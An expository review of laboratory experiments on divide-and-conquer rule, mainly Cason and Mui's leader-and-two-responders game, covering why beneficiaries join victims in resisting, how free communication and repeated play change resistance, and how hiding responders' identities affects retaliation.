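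The model predicts that victims will challenge more often than beneficiaries, because victims gain from winning whether or not they dislike the leader, while beneficiaries gain only if they do. Cason and Mui point out that their 2007 data show this pattern. The equilibrium in which some people choose at random also comes close to the frequencies in the treatment without messages. In that equilibrium, one beneficiary in six challenges. If each franc of the leader's income bothers people who dislike the leader as much as losing 0.4 francs, about 45 percent of victims challenge, and joint resistance follows 7.6 percent of transgressions, compared with 7.1 percent in the experiment. This close match is weak support, however, because the strength of the dislike was free to vary.

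The data can't show whether beneficiaries resist out of anger at the leader or sympathy for the victim. Cason and Mui note that their main results hold for any model in which some beneficiaries prefer the transgression to fail. A beneficiary who cares about the victim and ignores the leader would send the same messages and make the same choices as an angry one. An experiment could separate the two motives by changing the payoffs so that joint resistance ruined the leader but gave the victim nothing back. Only angry beneficiaries would then have a reason to resist.

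### Mistakes, habits and hopes of a reputation

Beneficiaries might also challenge for reasons that have nothing to do with the leader or the victim. The simplest is that they make mistakes. Economists often model mistakes with quantal response, which assumes that people usually choose the better option and err less often when the error would cost them more.

Mistakes of this kind fit some of the numbers well. Suppose that a participant facing two options, one worth 1 franc more than the other, picks the better one 73 percent of the time. If everyone plays this way and expects others to, about 52 percent of victims and 18 percent of beneficiaries challenge. Both figures are within the ranges that Cason and Mui found, even though the calculation assumes that everyone is selfish. Victims challenge more than beneficiaries because a mistake costs them less. When about one beneficiary in six challenges,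 a victim's two options are worth almost the same, so she challenges about half the time. The higher rate among victims is therefore poor evidence for the two-type model, since selfish players who make mistakes would produce it too.

The calculation is less accurate for lone challenges. It predicts that exactly one responder will challenge after about half of all transgressions, but the observed rate was 28 to 42 percent in the treatments without messages.

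The messages are stronger evidence against mistakes. Joint resistance depended almost entirely on what the beneficiary had signalled, whereas careless players who cared only about money should have resisted about equally often whatever they had said. A beneficiary who wrongly believed that resisting would earn her more might also have signalled resistance and then resisted. But she is unlikely to have stayed confused for 50 periods, because she wrote down her earnings after each one and would have seen that joining a successful challenge paid 7 and acquiescing paid 9.

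Habit is a more serious rival explanation. Outside the laboratory, people who side with a victim may need her help later, and those who take a share of the proceeds may get a bad name. Someone who has learned to side with victims might do so by reflex in a laboratory, where nobody can repay her. If so, the habit should weaken as she learns that it brings her no reward. Cason and Mui estimate that, in the treatment with messages, both victims and beneficiaries became less likely to challenge as the session went on, with most of the decline early. But the same decline would occur if people who were angry at leaders gave up after other responders failed to join them. Joint resistance also persisted, following 14.8 percent of transgressions after period 20.

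Habit and preference may both explain why a beneficiary resists. Someone who grew up learning to resent bullies may resist out of habit and also because she dislikes seeing them profit. The distinction matters mostly for predicting behavior, because a habit should fade with practice but a preference should last.

A beneficiary might also resist to raise her own future earnings by teaching leaders not to divide and conquer, since each session had only three leaders and she would meet each one again. A responder who is equally likely to be the victim or the beneficiary averages 5.5 under divide-and-conquer and earns 8 if the leader holds back. She meets any given leader in one period out of three, so each period in which he holds back is worth about 0.8 to her on average. Helping to defeat him costs her 2, so she gains overall only if he then holds back for at least about two and a half periods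 on average.

Leaders didn't learn that well. In the late periods of the treatment without messages, they held back in 7.5 percent of decisions, and responders jointly defeated them in about 6.6 percent. Even if every decision to hold back had resulted from an earlier defeat, each defeat would have led to only a little over one period of restraint. With messages the figure is about 2.2 periods, close to what a beneficiary needs. But that assumes that the victim always joins in and that leaders held back only because of earlier defeats. Beneficiaries may still have resisted in the hope of changing leaders' behavior, because they could have overestimated how much leaders would learn. The experiment that Cason and colleagues have planned with American citizens would remove this motive, because each participant decides only once.

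Two of these motives appear in the title of Rigdon and Smith's 2010 working paper, *The Role of Solidarity and Reputation Building in Coordinating Collective Resistance*. According to Cason and Mui, the treatments that Rigdon and Smith added to the original comparison gave further evidence that social preferences affect how people play this game. That supports the general idea behind the two-type model, but Cason and Mui don't report how much of the resistance came from solidarity and how much from reputation building.

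### Do people punish on someone else's behalf?

The second player in an ultimatum game punishes someone who has treated her badly. A beneficiary has gained 1 franc, so she is more like a bystander. Experiments on bystanders give mixed results.

In *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people would pay to punish unfairness that did not affect their own income. One participant had 100 points and could give any part of them to a second participant, who had none. A third participant, the observer, had 50 points and could spend some of them to reduce the first participant's income by 3 points for each point spent. Almost two-thirds of observers paid to punish people who gave away less than half, and they punished smaller gifts more heavily. Observers also punished people who failed to cooperate with a partner. Participants who had lost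 out punished much more heavily than observers did.

This result supports the idea that many people will pay to punish a stranger for mistreating another stranger. It is weaker evidence that they do so out of anger, because dislike of inequality can also explain it. An observer with 50 points is behind someone who has kept all 100. Spending 1 point to take away 3 narrows that gap by 2, and under Fehr and Schmidt's model a person who minds being behind strongly enough will do it. The beneficiary has no such motive, because she already has more than the leader, 9 points to 8.

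In a later variation on the design, Halliday (2022) gave the participant with the money the further option of taking from the other one, which is closer to what a leader does than merely failing to share. He argued that if this option changes how people behave, economists' understanding of social preferences should change as well. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, ran an experiment in India and the United Kingdom with several observers at once. Observers in both countries punished people who broke a norm, and observers who failed to punish were likely to be punished by other observers. Punishment was stronger in the United Kingdom than in India. The resistance game has no such second round, so a victim can't punish a beneficiary who deserts her.

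People who punish as outsiders also differ in their purposes. In an experiment, Kosfeld and Rustagi (2015) gave real leaders of groups that managed shared forests the power to punish members. Some leaders punished in ways that promoted equality and efficiency, while others punished indiscriminately, and forests under the indiscriminate leaders fared worse. If some responders are also indiscriminate, a two-type model leaves out part of the population. These responders could be identified because they would challenge leaders who had taken nothing, which neither self-interest nor anger at a transgression would explain.

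The clearest evidence against concern for victims as a motive comes from an ultimatum game with a third player, which Werner Güth and Eric van Damme published in 1998. One participant proposed how to divide a sum among all three, the second accepted or rejected the proposal, and the third had no say. If the second player rejected it, everyone got nothing. Proposers gave the powerless player very little but offered the second player enough to secure acceptance, much as a leader gives the beneficiary a share. Güth and van Damme couldn't clearly attribute any rejection to the powerless player's low share.

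People who get a decent share in that game may accept an offer that treats someone else badly because rejecting it is an expensive and rather ineffective way to object, not because they will tolerate almost any treatment of others. Suppose the proposer keeps 60, offers 50 to the second player and leaves 10 for the third. By rejecting, the second player gives up 50 to cost the proposer 60, and the third player loses her 10 as well. By contrast, a beneficiary who joins a successful challenge gives up 2 to cost the leader 8, and the victim ends up with 5 more than she would have had. Sympathy for the powerless player is no reason to reject the proposer's offer, and acting on anger at the proposer is expensive, so the same person could accept that offer and still join a challenge against the leader.

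## What does free conversation add to a yes-or-no signal?

A responder who can send only an X or a Y can announce what she plans to do, but she can't explain why, ask what would change the other responder's mind, or answer an objection. Strike organisers do all of these things before anyone walks out. The modest effect of a single signal may therefore understate how much communication can help.

Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer*, let the two responders write to each other in their own words. The messages were still non-binding. Joint resistance rose from 15 percent in the more restrictive treatments to 58 percent in this one, which they called Rich Communication.

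The 15 percent is almost exactly the rate that one private X or Y message produced in the 2012 paper when the experimenters regrouped people every period. At that rate, the leader still earns slightly more by transgressing than by holding back. At 58 percent, a leader who transgresses averages only about 3.4 on the payoffs in the first section's table. Free writing pushed resistance far above 25 percent, the rate at which a risk-neutral leader should stop transgressing, while restrictive messages left it well below.

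Joint resistance requires both responders to challenge, so at least 58 percent of beneficiaries who could talk freely must have given up money to defeat a leader who had just paid them. In the treatments of the 2012 paper, only about 10 to 30 percent of beneficiaries challenged.

Whether free conversation makes the whole group richer depends on how leaders react. With the same payoffs, the three players earn a combined 22 when the leader takes nothing, but an average of about 16.1 when the leader transgresses and meets joint resistance 58 percent of the time. With a single private signal, the group averaged about 19.2 per period. Because each act of joint resistance destroys so much, free conversation improves on that only if leaders transgress in less than about half of their decisions.

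### Would more rounds of signalling have been enough?

Unlike a single signal, a chat lets people write whatever they like and change their minds after hearing from each other. Either difference might explain the jump, but Cason and Mui found that being able to write freely mattered more than having several chances to indicate an intention.

Figures from the 2012 experiment suggest that the extra rounds would have helped few pairs. There was good reason to expect some benefit, because the responders in that experiment signalled simultaneously. A victim who had given up could learn too late that the beneficiary was willing to resist, and another round would have let her switch. But the beneficiary alone signalled resistance after only 78 of the 890 divide-and-conquer transgressions. If all 78 victims had switched, and those pairs had then resisted as often as pairs in which both had signalled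 resistance, joint resistance would have risen only from about 14 to 17 percent.

Beneficiaries signalled resistance after 306 of the 890 transgressions. If all of them had followed through and every victim had joined them, the resistance rate would have been 34 percent, compared with 58 percent under free conversation. The comparison is rough because the 2015 study had different participants and a different design. Still, the gap suggests that conversation did more than help willing beneficiaries find willing victims, and that it also led some beneficiaries to resist who would otherwise have ticked "acquiesce".

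Free conversation may help partly because it lets people state conditions. A signal of X or Y is unconditional, but many people's position is "I will if you will". A beneficiary who would join a determined victim, but doubts that this victim is determined, has to pick one letter, and Y may be the more honest choice. In free text she can state the condition, and the victim can meet it.

Two other experiments had similar results. In a price-fixing game, Cooper and Kühn found that even minimal communication increased collusion at first, but the increase soon collapsed when participants could not tell each other how their choices would depend on what others did. Oprea, Charness and Friedman studied groups of four who could contribute to a common project. Some groups could adjust their contributions continuously, which gave them many chances to show goodwill and respond to it. This helped little,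 apparently because people still could not coordinate. The coordination problems disappeared when groups had a rich form of communication.

### What the responders wrote

To study free text, researchers use content analysis. Coders assign each message to categories, such as a proposal to resist or to acquiesce, and the researchers then compare how often different people's messages fall into each category.

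Coding messages depends on judgement, so researchers check whether coders who work separately agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because if nearly all messages fall into one category, two careless coders will agree most of the time by chance. Jacob Cohen's coefficient of agreement, which Cason and Mui cite in their study of groups as players, corrects for this. If two coders agree on 90 percent of messages and would agree on 80 percent by chance, the coefficient is 0.5, because they have achieved half of the possible improvement over chance.

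In the working-paper version of the free-writing study, Cason and Mui report that victims joined the conversation sooner and more vigorously than beneficiaries, who more often proposed that both responders acquiesce.

The payoffs help explain this. A victim gains 5 francs if the two resist together, so she has a strong reason to write first and keep writing. A beneficiary loses 2, so if she cares only about money, she would rather not discuss it. If she doesn't intend to join, her proposal to acquiesce is also decent advice, because it saves the victim the 1 franc that a lone challenge would cost.

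Some beneficiaries used free conversation to try to talk victims out of resisting, but joint resistance still rose. Because conversation lets both sides argue, it might help the leader in a game with a larger bribe or a costlier challenge.

### Why words that bind nobody might work

In theory, the words of a beneficiary who cares only about money should have no effect, but economists have proposed several reasons why conversation changes behaviour anyway. He, Offerman and van de Ven designed an experiment to separate three of them in social dilemmas, where each person gains by being selfish but all lose if everyone is. Talking may make strangers feel closer, help people judge whether the other person is cooperative, and let them make promises, which some people dislike breaking. The researchers found that judging the other person and making promises mattered most.

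In Cason and Mui's two-type model, simple signals also work by helping players judge each other's types. Free writing should make this easier. Most victims in the 2012 experiment signalled resistance, so a beneficiary could learn little from the signal about how serious a particular victim was. She could learn much more from several sentences written by that victim. Wang and Houser suggest a similar reason why natural language coordinates people better than bare statements of intention. They hypothesize that people respond not only to what a writer says she will do but also to her attitude, meaning how strongly she wants others to follow her message.

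This kind of reassurance could change a beneficiary's decision without changing her feelings about the leader. Suppose again that each franc the leader earns bothers her as much as losing *a* francs of her own. If she thinks the victim has a 45 percent chance of challenging, joining is worthwhile only if *a* is above about 0.40. If the conversation convinces her that the chance is 95 percent, the threshold falls to about 0.26. A mildly annoyed beneficiary, whose *a* lies between these thresholds, would stay out in the first case and join in the second.

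Promises work differently, because a beneficiary who has told the victim "I'm in" may feel bad about going back on it. She will keep her word if breaking it would bother her more than losing 2 francs. Judging by what participants earned in the 2012 study, 2 francs were worth roughly 20 US cents, so even a slight dislike of lying would be enough. The same dislike might not outweigh a bribe worth a month's wages.

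This leaves open why a selfish person who hates breaking promises would make one, since she can simply decline. A simultaneous signal makes declining easy, because she ticks Y before she has heard from the victim. In a conversation the victim can ask her directly, and she must refuse, change the subject or agree. Victims wrote sooner, so many beneficiaries probably had a message to answer before they had taken a position. Some plausibly agreed because refusing was awkward and then felt bound, though the two findings about who wrote what do not establish this.

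People may also take a promise typed in their own words more seriously than a ticked box. In the 2012 experiment, when both members of a pair had signalled that they would resist, the pair failed to follow through about half the time.

Feeling closer to the other person appeared less important in the experiment by He and her co-authors, but it could matter more in the resistance game because the leader took no part in the responders' conversation. As calculated in the third section, a beneficiary prefers joint resistance if she values the victim's francs at more than 0.4 of her own and gives no weight to the leader's losses. Conversation can make her feel closer to the victim while the leader remains a stranger. If the leader could also write to her, to explain himself or remind her that he had paid her, the victim would probably lose some of that advantage.

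Conversation can also let both responders settle on one plan. In a second study, of coordination between people whose interests partly conflict, He, Offerman and van de Ven assume that players ignore whatever they have said unless they reach an agreement that makes neither worse off. In the resistance game, if neither responder would otherwise resist, a beneficiary who cares only about money gets 9 without an agreement and 7 with an agreement to resist, so the pair can never agree to resist and their talk has no effect. A beneficiary who dislikes the leader's gain enough prefers the agreement, as the victim does, and both can then rely on it. On this view, conversation succeeds only with beneficiaries who already had some reason to resist, and the 58 percent figure would mean that most beneficiaries do.

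### When is a promise against one's own interest believable?

In *An Experimental Study on the Effects of Communication, Credibility, and Clustering*, Charness, Feri and colleagues compared free and restricted messages among 432 participants at the University of Cologne, who played a stag hunt with a third action added. If both players chose this action, they earned the highest joint payoff. But it never paid an individual more than the safest action, whatever the other player did, so a self-interested player had no reason to choose it or to believe anyone who promised to. Likewise, a self-interested beneficiary has no reason to challenge, and others have no reason to believe a promise to do so.

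Participants were in networks of eight, each linked to four others. In each of 40 rounds, they had 90 seconds to message their neighbours, and then each chose an action and played against one neighbour picked at random. Some could send only a letter standing for one of the three actions, which they could change during the 90 seconds. Others could chat freely, and a control group could send nothing.

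In every treatment, some people tried the cooperative action early on. Without messages, cooperation soon fell to almost nothing, and with letters it fell only slightly more slowly. With free chat, it stayed well above 90 percent. Letters did not sustain cooperation even though people could revise them as often as they liked within the time limit, which agrees with Cason and Mui's finding that repeated chances to signal are not the main factor.

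Charness and colleagues offer credibility as the explanation. Their model predicts that people will believe a free-form message more readily than a letter, and a measure of credibility they built from the data supported the prediction.

Letters raised cooperation considerably when Charness and colleagues put people in pairs and had each person exchange letters with the one she would actually play against. Letters also worked well in an ordinary stag hunt without the third action. The responders in the resistance game are also a pair and know exactly whom they are writing to, yet a single letter did little for them. The most likely reason is that the beneficiary loses by cooperating, whereas in the Cologne game both players gained when they cooperated.

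The motive that Charness and colleagues assume, a liking for the outcome with the highest total payoff, also works against resistance in Cason and Mui's game. As the third section explained, that preference favours acquiescing once the leader has transgressed. The Cologne experiment is good evidence that free text can make an unprofitable promise believable, but it can't explain why a beneficiary would want to make one.

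### Do people need to threaten each other?

Conversation may work because people use it to agree on punishments for anyone who lets the others down. If so, it would do little for the two responders in a single encounter, because they can't punish each other afterwards.

Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues tested this in *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma*, an experiment about theft with students in five countries. Groups of five stayed together for 24 periods. In each period, everyone divided ten tokens among producing wealth, stealing from other members, protecting their own wealth and protecting the whole group's. If everyone only produced, each person would earn 70 per period. Selfish players would put seven tokens into theft and three into production, and earn 39.

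Ahn and colleagues let some groups chat for two to four minutes before the first period and in each of five breaks. These groups stole less than half as much as groups that could not chat, and they spent about 70 percent less on private protection. Chatting also reduced theft more than an option to pay for compulsory protection did in a related experiment, although that option should have appealed even to selfish players.

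To test whether threats were responsible, the researchers varied what participants could learn about one another. In one chat treatment, participants could look up how much each member had produced, stolen and lost to theft, so a group could agree to identify any thief and steal from him in return. In the other treatment, they saw only each member's total wealth and latest gain, which made such a threat much harder to carry out. Results in the two treatments were statistically indistinguishable, though cooperation was slightly lower in the one with less information.

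The content of the messages supports the same conclusion. Groups that talked more about punishing thieves did no better than groups that hardly mentioned it. Groups with more agreement on a plan that didn't mention punishment stole less and produced more. This is a correlation, and groups with many honest members may find it easier to agree. The comparison between the two chat treatments doesn't have that problem, because the experimenters controlled the information.

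Agreement reduced stealing even though a thief could complain about theft in the chat without being exposed. The numbers that identified people in the chat were different from those that identified them during play, and they varied from one member to another.

However, the groups stayed together for 24 periods, so each member had a selfish reason to keep the agreement. If trust broke down, everyone would lose the future earnings it made possible. Two responders who meet only once don't have this incentive. Ahn and colleagues show that conversation can work without credible threats against individuals, but not that it can work without any prospect of further dealings.

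Outside the laboratory, conversation may also help bystanders work out what an attacker intends. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, argue that divide-and-conquer often succeeds because bystanders can't tell whether the attacker has a quarrel with one target alone or plans to attack others too. If it is reasonable to think the quarrel is with that target alone, they stay out, and the isolated victim surrenders. In their theory, division is easier when attacks are expensive and when one victim's fate is a weaker guide to what will happen to the next.

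A victim who can speak can try to persuade the others that the leader will target them too. In Cason and Mui's game there is little to argue about, since everyone knows the payoffs and knows that the leader gains the same amount from taking from either responder. Removing doubt about the leader's intentions therefore probably contributed little to the rise from 15 to 58 percent, and conversation may help real victims in a way the game leaves out.

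### When every player is a group

Individuals in these experiments argue only with the other responder. Real parties to a dispute also argue among themselves before they act, which could change what they decide. In their other 2015 study, Cason and Mui put a group in every role and found that groups transgressed and resisted at the same rates as individuals.

Earlier research gave good reasons to expect groups to behave differently from individuals. Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter titled their 2012 review *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*. Psychologists have long studied the discontinuity effect, a tendency for relations between groups to be more competitive than relations between individuals. If groups are more selfish than individuals, leader groups should take more often and beneficiary groups should be quicker to accept their share.

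But other research suggested that groups would resist more. Francesco Feri, Bernd Irlenbusch and Sutter had found that teams coordinate more efficiently than individuals, and resistance is partly a coordination problem. A victim group that reasons well about the odds might also see that even a small chance of help justifies a challenge.

How a group settles its disagreements also affects whether it resists. Suppose people join groups of three at random, and a third of individuals would be willing to resist as beneficiaries. If the majority in each group decides, about 26 percent of groups will resist. If one willing member can persuade the other two, about 70 percent will. If a single reluctant member can block resistance, fewer than 4 percent will.

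These influences pull in opposite directions, so equal rates do not mean that groups and individuals think alike. Groups may have been both greedier and better coordinated, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. If so, the balance could tip in another setting. A larger bribe, for example, might make greed matter more.

The design also makes a modest difference hard to detect, because putting a group in every role means each game needs more people. With three-member groups, for example, a game would need nine participants instead of the three needed with individual players, so the same number of recruits would give a third as many independent games. If the experiment finds no difference, there may still be one too small for it to detect.

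Communication between responders reduced transgression among groups, as it had among individuals, even though the same players met repeatedly. This finding holds whether or not greed and coordination cancelled out, because it comes from comparing groups that could communicate with groups that could not.

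## Does dealing with the same leader repeatedly help the responders?

Conversation can help two responders who will never meet again. But most people live under the same ruler and alongside the same neighbours for years, and Weingast based his answer to divide-and-conquer rule on that fact. A beneficiary who abandons the victim this year may need the victim's help next year, so she has a selfish reason to join the resistance now.

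Cason and Mui argue that a leader who faces the same responders repeatedly can use what he has seen to choose his next victim. A beneficiary who expects this may acquiesce even if she wants him defeated.

### Weingast's argument

In the repeated game, the same three players meet period after period with no known end. Cason and Mui set out the trigger strategies that Weingast had in mind:

- As long as both responders have challenged every past transgression, the leader takes nothing, and both would challenge him if he did.
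- Once either responder has acquiesced to a transgression, the leader takes from both of them in every later period, and neither challenges.

If everyone follows these rules, no transgression ever occurs. The rules form an equilibrium only if a beneficiary would challenge when her turn came, which depends on how much she values future earnings. The discount factor, δ, measures this as the value today of one franc earned next period. It can reflect impatience or the chance that the players will meet again. One franc in every period from the next one onwards is worth δ/(1 − δ) today.

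Suppose the leader takes from A and shares with B, and A challenges. If B challenges too, she gets 7 now, and the leader then leaves both responders alone, so she gets 8 in every later period. If B acquiesces, she gets 9 now and 2 in every later period. Her totals are:

- challenge: 7 + 8δ/(1 − δ)
- acquiesce: 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Challenging is at least as good as not challenging if 6δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which is true when δ is at least 1/4. Even a purely selfish beneficiary would therefore be willing to resist with only a one-in-four chance of another period.

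The other two players have no reason to break the rules either. Challenging benefits the victim both immediately and later. A leader who transgresses earns 0 instead of 6 in that period, and he gains nothing afterwards because both responders have challenged him.

If B acquiesces once, the collapse these strategies threaten punishes A, who did nothing wrong, as much as B. It also rewards the leader, who then earns 12 per period. Both responders would do better if they forgave the lapse and resisted together, but if they expect to forgive it, B has less to fear from acquiescing.

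Repetition makes restraint by the leader possible but does not guarantee it. Cason and Mui note that when players are selfish, the game also has an equilibrium in which, in every period, the leader takes from A and shares with B, and both responders acquiesce.

### How the leader can use the past

Weingast's leader responds to past resistance only by holding back. Cason and Mui consider a leader who first tries to break the resistance. He takes from A and shares with B. If B acquiesces, he continues. If B challenges, he takes from B in the next period and offers A a share. If A accepts, he keeps taking from B. He gives up only if A also resists when offered a share.

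The table compares B's choices under both kinds of leader, with δ at 7/8, the chance in one of Cason and Mui's treatments that a group would stay together for another period. The totals were calculated from the payoff table and do not appear in their paper.

| Leader's behaviour | B's choice as beneficiary | What follows | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger strategy | Challenges with A | No more transgressions | 63 |
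| Trigger strategy | Acquiesces | Leader takes from both for good | 23 |
| Retaliation | Acquiesces | B stays the beneficiary for good | 72 |
| Retaliation | Challenges with A | B becomes the victim, A joins her, leader gives up | about 62 |
| Retaliation | Challenges with A | B becomes the victim, A takes the share | about 20 |

Under the trigger strategy, B earns nearly three times as much by resisting as by acquiescing. When the leader retaliates, B earns 72 by acquiescing and about 62 by resisting, even if A is certain to repay her loyalty. If A does not repay it, she earns about 20 by resisting. A selfish beneficiary therefore never resists a leader who retaliates, however long the game is likely to last.

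A beneficiary who dislikes the leader's gain might still resist. Suppose that each franc the leader earns from transgressing bothers her as much as losing half a franc of her own. In a single encounter, she would join the resistance if she thought the victim, A, had more than a one-in-three chance of challenging. When the leader retaliates, she must also consider what A will do once she is the victim and A is the beneficiary. Even if she is sure that A will challenge now, she should resist only if she thinks it at least 68 percent likely that A would later turn down the leader's share. She learns little about this from A's challenge as a victim, because a selfish victim would challenge too.

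Repetition also makes transgression less risky for the leader. Suppose that every victim challenges. In a single encounter, a leader would do better to hold back if more than 25 percent of beneficiaries were willing to resist. In a repeated game, a leader who retaliates can learn whether his responders are selfish or willing to resist. If the first beneficiary is selfish, the leader gains 16 in total compared with holding back from the start (again at δ = 7/8). If only the other responder is selfish, the leader gains 8. If both resist, he loses about 11 before he stops. Transgression is therefore worth trying unless more than about 73 percent of beneficiaries are willing to resist.

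The threat of retaliation is believable because the leader earns 8 whichever responder he takes from, so retaliating costs him nothing. Rulers outside the laboratory often have to pay for police and prisons to punish people. *Reputation and Risk in Regimes* (2024), a theoretical study of protest, points out that a regime that takes no pleasure in punishing dissidents has nothing to gain from it once their attack has failed. Citizens may therefore doubt the threat unless the regime has a reputation for carrying it out. Rulers who control benefits are more like the leader in the experiment. Mexico's long-dominant party, the PRI, could decide which localities to reward and which to punish, and moving money between towns costs a government little.

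### The experiment

Cason and Mui ran 42 sessions, with 378 participants, in which the same three people stayed together for several rounds. They compared these with the random-matching sessions from their 2007 study, which had another 144 participants. The figures here come from their April 2012 working paper. The *Economic Journal* published the study in 2014, and the published abstract has the same main conclusions, that repetition alone falls far short of stopping leaders and that communication between responders is critical.

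The sessions used three kinds of repeated game:

- In the 50-round games, the same three people played together for the whole session.
- In the eight-round games, the experimenters regrouped everyone after every eighth round, so each session contained six games.
- In the random-length games, an experimenter threw an eight-sided die on the floor after each round and announced the result. The group split up if the die showed 8 and otherwise stayed together.

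Random-length games always had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, so their expected length was eight rounds, which made them comparable with the eight-round games. The difference was that only players in the eight-round games knew which round would be the last.

Each kind of game had six sessions without messages and six with the same private X or Y messages as in the single encounters. In six more sessions of the eight-round game, also without messages, the leader was not told which responder had resisted him.

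### How much did repetition reduce transgression?

The table gives session averages after period 20, with joint resistance as a share of divide-and-conquer transgressions.

| Percent | Leaders transgressed, no messages | Leaders transgressed, with messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 92.5 | 75.3 | 7.1 | 14.8 |
| 50-round games | 67.4 | 44.3 | 14.0 | 22.4 |
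| Eight-round games | 79.8 | 60.1 | 8.4 | 16.0 |
| Random-length games | 87.9 | 53.2 | 9.5 | 26.9 |

Without messages, leaders transgressed less in every kind of repeated game than under random matching. But they still transgressed about two-thirds of the time in the 50-round games, and more often in the other repeated games. Although the condition for the trigger strategies to work was easy to meet, most groups did not reach the outcome those strategies allow.

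Repetition helped responders least in the random-length games, which are closest to Weingast's model. In five of the six sessions without messages, leaders transgressed between 93 and 100 percent of the time. The average for those five was 97.4 percent, which is higher than the average under random matching. In the remaining session, leaders transgressed only 40 percent of the time, which lowered the average for all six to 87.9 percent.

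Cason and Mui write in their summary that repetition alone reduces transgression, but their tests clearly support this only for the 50-round games. They call the reduction in the eight-round games "marginally significant" and find no significant change in the random-length games.

Cason and Mui also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. These tests give half the probability an ordinary two-tailed test would, so it is easier to get a significant result. They justified this by saying they expected both communication and repetition to increase resistance and reduce transgression. That is reasonable for communication but less convincing for repetition, because their own theory explains how a leader can use repetition against the responders. With a two-tailed test, the result for the 50-round games would still be significant at the 5 percent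 level. For the eight-round games, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance would be about one in six.

In each of the six groups of repeated-game sessions in the table, the highest and lowest rates of transgression were at least 40 percentage points apart. In the 50-round games without messages, they ranged from 41 to 99 percent. With this much variation and only six sessions of each kind, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect, so the results for the shorter games don't show whether repetition helped a little or not at all.

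Knowing when the game would end made no significant difference. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by cheating in any round, whatever the other does. If they know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. The economist Pedro Dal Bó found that people do cooperate more in that game when the end is random.

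This reasoning fails in the resistance game because a single round has several equilibria. Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed that in games of this kind, players can use the last round to reward earlier choices. Since the leader earns 8 whichever responder he takes from, all three players could expect him to favor a beneficiary in the last round if she resisted in the round before, and to take from her if she did not. Resisting would cost her 2 francs but earn her 9 in the last round instead of 2. This could deter the leader in every round but the last.

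That equilibrium would require the leader to reward someone who had just defeated him, but actual leaders did the opposite. The experiment is consistent with Benoit and Krishna in that it found no sharp difference between fixed and random endings, but it does not show that anyone used the last round in this way.

### Did leaders punish beneficiaries who resisted?

To look for retaliation, Cason and Mui examined eight-round games in which the leader began by dividing and conquering and transgressed in at least six rounds. In nine of these games, the beneficiary alone challenged in the first round, and in eight of the nine the leader then took from her. In another 13, both responders challenged in the first round, and in ten of those the leader then took from the beneficiary.

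These counts are small and leave out leaders who stopped transgressing after they met resistance, so the figure of eight in nine does not mean that a beneficiary who resisted had an 89 percent chance of becoming a victim. A broader analysis, which pooled all the repeated games and compared each leader with himself, avoids this problem. The odds that a leader would switch to taking from the beneficiary, rather than keep the same victim, were about 2.3 times as high when she had resisted as when she had not. A challenge by the victim had no detectable effect.

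Resistance by a beneficiary could also make the leader stop. In the same pooled analysis, it multiplied the odds of his switching to no transgression by about 2.2. In 30 of the eight-round games, the leader tried to divide and conquer at least once but took nothing in at least half the rounds, including the last. A beneficiary had resisted in 26 of those 30 games.

A beneficiary who challenged the leader was more likely to be the next victim than if she had kept quiet, but leaders seldom learned to hold back unless some beneficiary had resisted. Cason and Mui call repetition "a two-edged sword" for this reason.

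### Hiding who had resisted

If beneficiaries acquiesce because they fear retaliation, they should resist more when the leader cannot tell who they are. In the follow-up sessions, the same three participants still stayed together for eight rounds, but the computer shuffled the labels "Person 2" and "Person 3" between the two responders in every round. After a beneficiary resisted, the leader knew that one of the two responders had done it, but not which one. The responders could still keep track of each other, since each knew the other was always the same person.

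Beneficiaries resisted much more often in these sessions, as the following rates for periods 21 to 48 show.

| Percent of divide-and-conquer transgressions | Leader could tell who had resisted | Leader could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary challenged | 12.8 | 30.2 |
| Both responders challenged | 8.4 | 24.8 |

Joint resistance nearly tripled, to 24.8 percent, without any messages between the responders. At that rate, a leader averages 6.02 from each divide-and-conquer transgression, compared with 6 from taking nothing, so hiding the responders' identities removed almost all the gain from transgressing. Cason and Mui do not report how often leaders transgressed in these sessions, so it is unclear how many held back as a result.

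The evidence for this comparison is stronger than for most of the others. The theory predicted the direction of the change, so a one-tailed test is appropriate, and the result for beneficiaries would remain significant at the 5 percent level with a two-tailed test. Cason and Mui also designed these sessions to follow up on earlier ones and test an explanation they had drawn from them.

The explanation may still be incomplete, because shuffling the labels removed the beneficiary's lasting privilege as well as the threat. With fixed labels, a beneficiary who acquiesces from the first of eight rounds can hope to earn 9 in every round, or 72 in total. If the labels change at random, she earns 9 in the first round and is then equally likely to be the victim or the beneficiary, so she averages 5.5 in each of the other seven rounds and her expected total falls to 47.5.

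If she instead joins the victim and the leader stops at once, she earns 63. Even a purely selfish beneficiary who is sure that the victim will challenge should resist in the first round if she thinks there is more than about one chance in nine that a single defeat will stop the leader for the rest of the game. So resistance could have risen because beneficiaries no longer feared being picked out, because they no longer had a secure position to protect, or for both reasons. An experiment could separate these motives by fixing the labels and forbidding the leader to change his victim, so that beneficiaries keep their privilege without facing any threat.

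### Why resistance comes early

The averages for repeated games understate how many pairs of responders resist. Once a pair succeeds in making the leader give up, it has no more transgressions to challenge and stops appearing in the data. Pairs that never resist keep facing transgressions until the game ends, and each transgression counts in the average.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose ten groups play eight rounds each. In three groups, the leader transgresses in the first two rounds, both responders challenge each time, and the leader then stops transgressing. In the other seven, the leader transgresses in every round and never meets joint resistance. Thirty percent of the pairs have resisted jointly, and all of them made the leader stop. But only 6 of the 62 transgressions met joint resistance, which is just under 10 percent. That is about the same as the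 averages for the eight-round and random-length games without messages.

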